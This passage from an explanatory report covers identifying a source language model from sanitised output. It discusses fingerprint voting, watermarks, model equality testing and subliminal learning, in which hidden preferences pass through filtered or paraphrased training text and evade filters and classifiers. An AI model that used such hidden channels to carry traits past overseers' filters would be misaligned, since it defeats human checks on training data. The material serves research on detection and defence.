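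The same applies to the Oak Ridge filter. If LLMmap identifies the right model at its average rate and its errors are spread evenly over the eight other models, the right model has a 95% chance of being the one named most often after about 90 runs. For the models LLMmap identified least often, the most frequent name would probably be wrong. An adaptive observer could still compare the whole pattern of names with the patterns that filtered text from each candidate usually produces, because a model that LLMmap regularly mistakes for the same two others is recognisable by those mistakes.

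Planted marks also become easier to detect with more text. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) trained a model to favour certain tokens when it writes in French. To check for the mark, they joined the replies to many French prompts and counted those tokens. Detection improved sharply with the number of prompts, and 1,000 were enough in all their robustness tests. That number does not apply to natural fingerprints, because the owner of a watermark knows which tokens to count.

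The limit in the checklist has to be much stricter if an observer can pool replies. If the observer takes a majority vote over 1,000 independent replies, keeping the vote's accuracy to 60% requires keeping the accuracy for a single reply below about 50.4%. Confirming a limit that close to chance takes more than 42,000 test answers. A provider that has tested a few hundred can make a claim about someone who sees one reply, but not about a regular customer who sees many.

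Yuan and colleagues found that deliberate rewriting could make classifiers attribute an average of 60.8% of texts to a chosen model other than the true source, so more evidence for a label doesn't guarantee that it names the true source.

### Comparing two sets of outputs

An observer with many outputs can compare two whole sets of replies instead of making a prediction about each reply. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of this kind for customers who want to know whether a service runs the model it advertises. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of replies could come from the same distribution.

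Their measure, the *maximum mean discrepancy*, compares the similarity of replies within each set with the similarity between the sets:

$$\text{MMD}=\mathbb E[s(x,x')]+\mathbb E[s(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb E[s(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two replies from one source and $y$ and $y'$ are two from the other, all answering the same prompt. The similarity $s$ is the number of positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose that two replies from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, two from the service match at 10, and one from each match at 8. The discrepancy is then $12+10-16=6$. To judge whether 6 is large, the customer can shuffle the labels "service" and "trusted copy" many times and recompute the discrepancy each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of 6 or more, the customer concludes that the sources differ.

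In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, ten replies per prompt from each source and at most 50 tokens per reply. The test's *power*, the probability of detecting a real difference, had a median of 77.4% for compressed and watermarked versions of a model. The test detected nearly every substitution of a different model, except some within the Llama family, such as between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, where its power was 75%.

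That is the same pair as in the voting example, and 250 replies from each source is a similar amount of evidence. The results are not directly comparable, because the customer here knows the prompts and has unsanitised text, and the test shows only whether the sources differ. Still, the similar sample sizes make it less surprising that a few hundred weak clues can expose a difference.

The same test detected fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the new training text was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied it to commercial services, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 of 31 offerings of Llama models differed from the weights Meta had released.

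A later paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), found the test less dependable. The test's power stayed below 20% for compressed versions of smaller models and was usually close to 5%, its false-alarm rate. The paper also found that two copies of the same model could look quite different when run on different software, even at a reputable host. A positive result may therefore reflect a difference in the serving software rather than the model.

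To test a sanitiser this way, the tester has to sanitise both models' answers before comparing them. Rewriting changes the distribution of almost any text, so comparing sanitised replies with an unsanitised reference will show a difference even if both came from the same model. Counting matches at the same position is a poor measure for rewritten text, because one added word near the beginning shifts every later word. Similarity measures based on word counts or embeddings would probably work better.

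A negative result, like a failed classifier, does not prove that two distributions are the same. Gao and colleagues point out that their measure can be zero even when the distributions differ.

### What a failed classifier leaves open

Before concluding that a sanitiser has removed the signal, the tester should check that the classifier could have found one. A simple way is to plant a known difference, such as a particular phrase added to 10% of one model's sanitised answers. A classifier using only that phrase could tell two models apart with at most 55% accuracy. A classifier that misses the phrase would probably miss a natural difference of the same size. If accuracy is still rising at the largest amount of training text tried, an observer with more text may do better.

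A stronger reason for caution is *subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a trait from its teacher's text even though the text seems unrelated to the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues. A teacher model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a copy of the same model on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, so the numbers carried information about the teacher that the filter had missed.

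Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, summarise a theorem that helps to explain this. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, one small enough training step on any text the teacher wrote, whatever its topic, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. Training on thousands of examples adds these small steps together. The theorem covers text that the teacher wrote, so it doesn't guarantee this effect for text that another model has rewritten.

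In a 2026 experiment, Gisler and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences that never mentioned animals. They discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning or contained a suspicious keyword, then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. When the animal was the dolphin, this copy chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than a copy trained on neutral paraphrases. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and only two to three points for elephants and wolves, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. The effect was about as strong when the model instructed to love dolphins paraphrased insults to dolphins.

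*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same kind of transfer through paraphrases for Llama 3.1 8B and a preference for tigers. In both studies, the model with the preference wrote the paraphrases. The studies therefore show that a rewriter can leave traces of itself in faithful paraphrases, but they don't show whether a neutral rewriter would preserve traces of the model that wrote the original text.

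In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested paraphrasing as a defence. Students still acquired the teacher's preference in many cases. However, the researchers paraphrased only the prompts, not the teacher's answers, so the result is little evidence about whether sanitising outputs works.

*Phantom Transfer* comes closest to testing a sanitiser. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a hidden preference could survive after a different model paraphrased every training answer. However, a classifier that sorted single unparaphrased examples into five groups was right only about 30% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

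These experiments also have limits. Transfer varies widely between models and traits. According to Egan and colleagues, two earlier studies found that the trait disappeared when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect is a by-product of LoRA fine-tuning, and notes that OpenAI does not disclose how its own fine-tuning service works. Most importantly, none of these experiments involved identifying an unknown model from sanitised text. They do show that text can carry information that readers, filters and some classifiers miss, so a classifier's failure is poor proof that nothing remains.

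### When blocking is possible

If the candidates' outputs have exactly the same distribution after sanitising, no observer can identify the source better than chance. More text doesn't help if the candidates' sequences of replies also have the same distribution.

Making the distributions almost the same may not be enough. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between two models' sanitised replies. For $k$ independent replies,

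$$\text{best accuracy}\le\frac12+\frac{k\delta}{2}$$

To guarantee at most 60% accuracy for an observer with 1,000 replies, the provider needs a distance of no more than 0.0002. This strictness is justified because even a rare slip can bring the observer's accuracy close to 60%. Suppose that two models' sanitised replies are identical except that one model gives its name once in 5,000 replies. A classifier that sees one reply can be right at most 50.01% of the time, which no ordinary test could distinguish from guessing. In 1,000 replies the name has an 18% chance of appearing, so the observer's accuracy rises to 59%.

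Measurement alone can't establish protection at that level, so the design of the service has to provide it. One option is to discard the model's prose. For example, a weather service could have the model record only the temperature, the chance of rain and a warning level, and have a fixed program write the forecast from that record. The forecast can't reveal more about the model than the record does. If every candidate model records the same values for the same weather data, the forecasts are identical and the inference is impossible.

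This works only where the values leave a model almost no choice. If one model issues storm warnings slightly more readily than another, an observer can detect the difference by collecting forecasts. Tasks that look restrictive can still leave a model much more choice, as the rewriting tasks in the Modarres study did.
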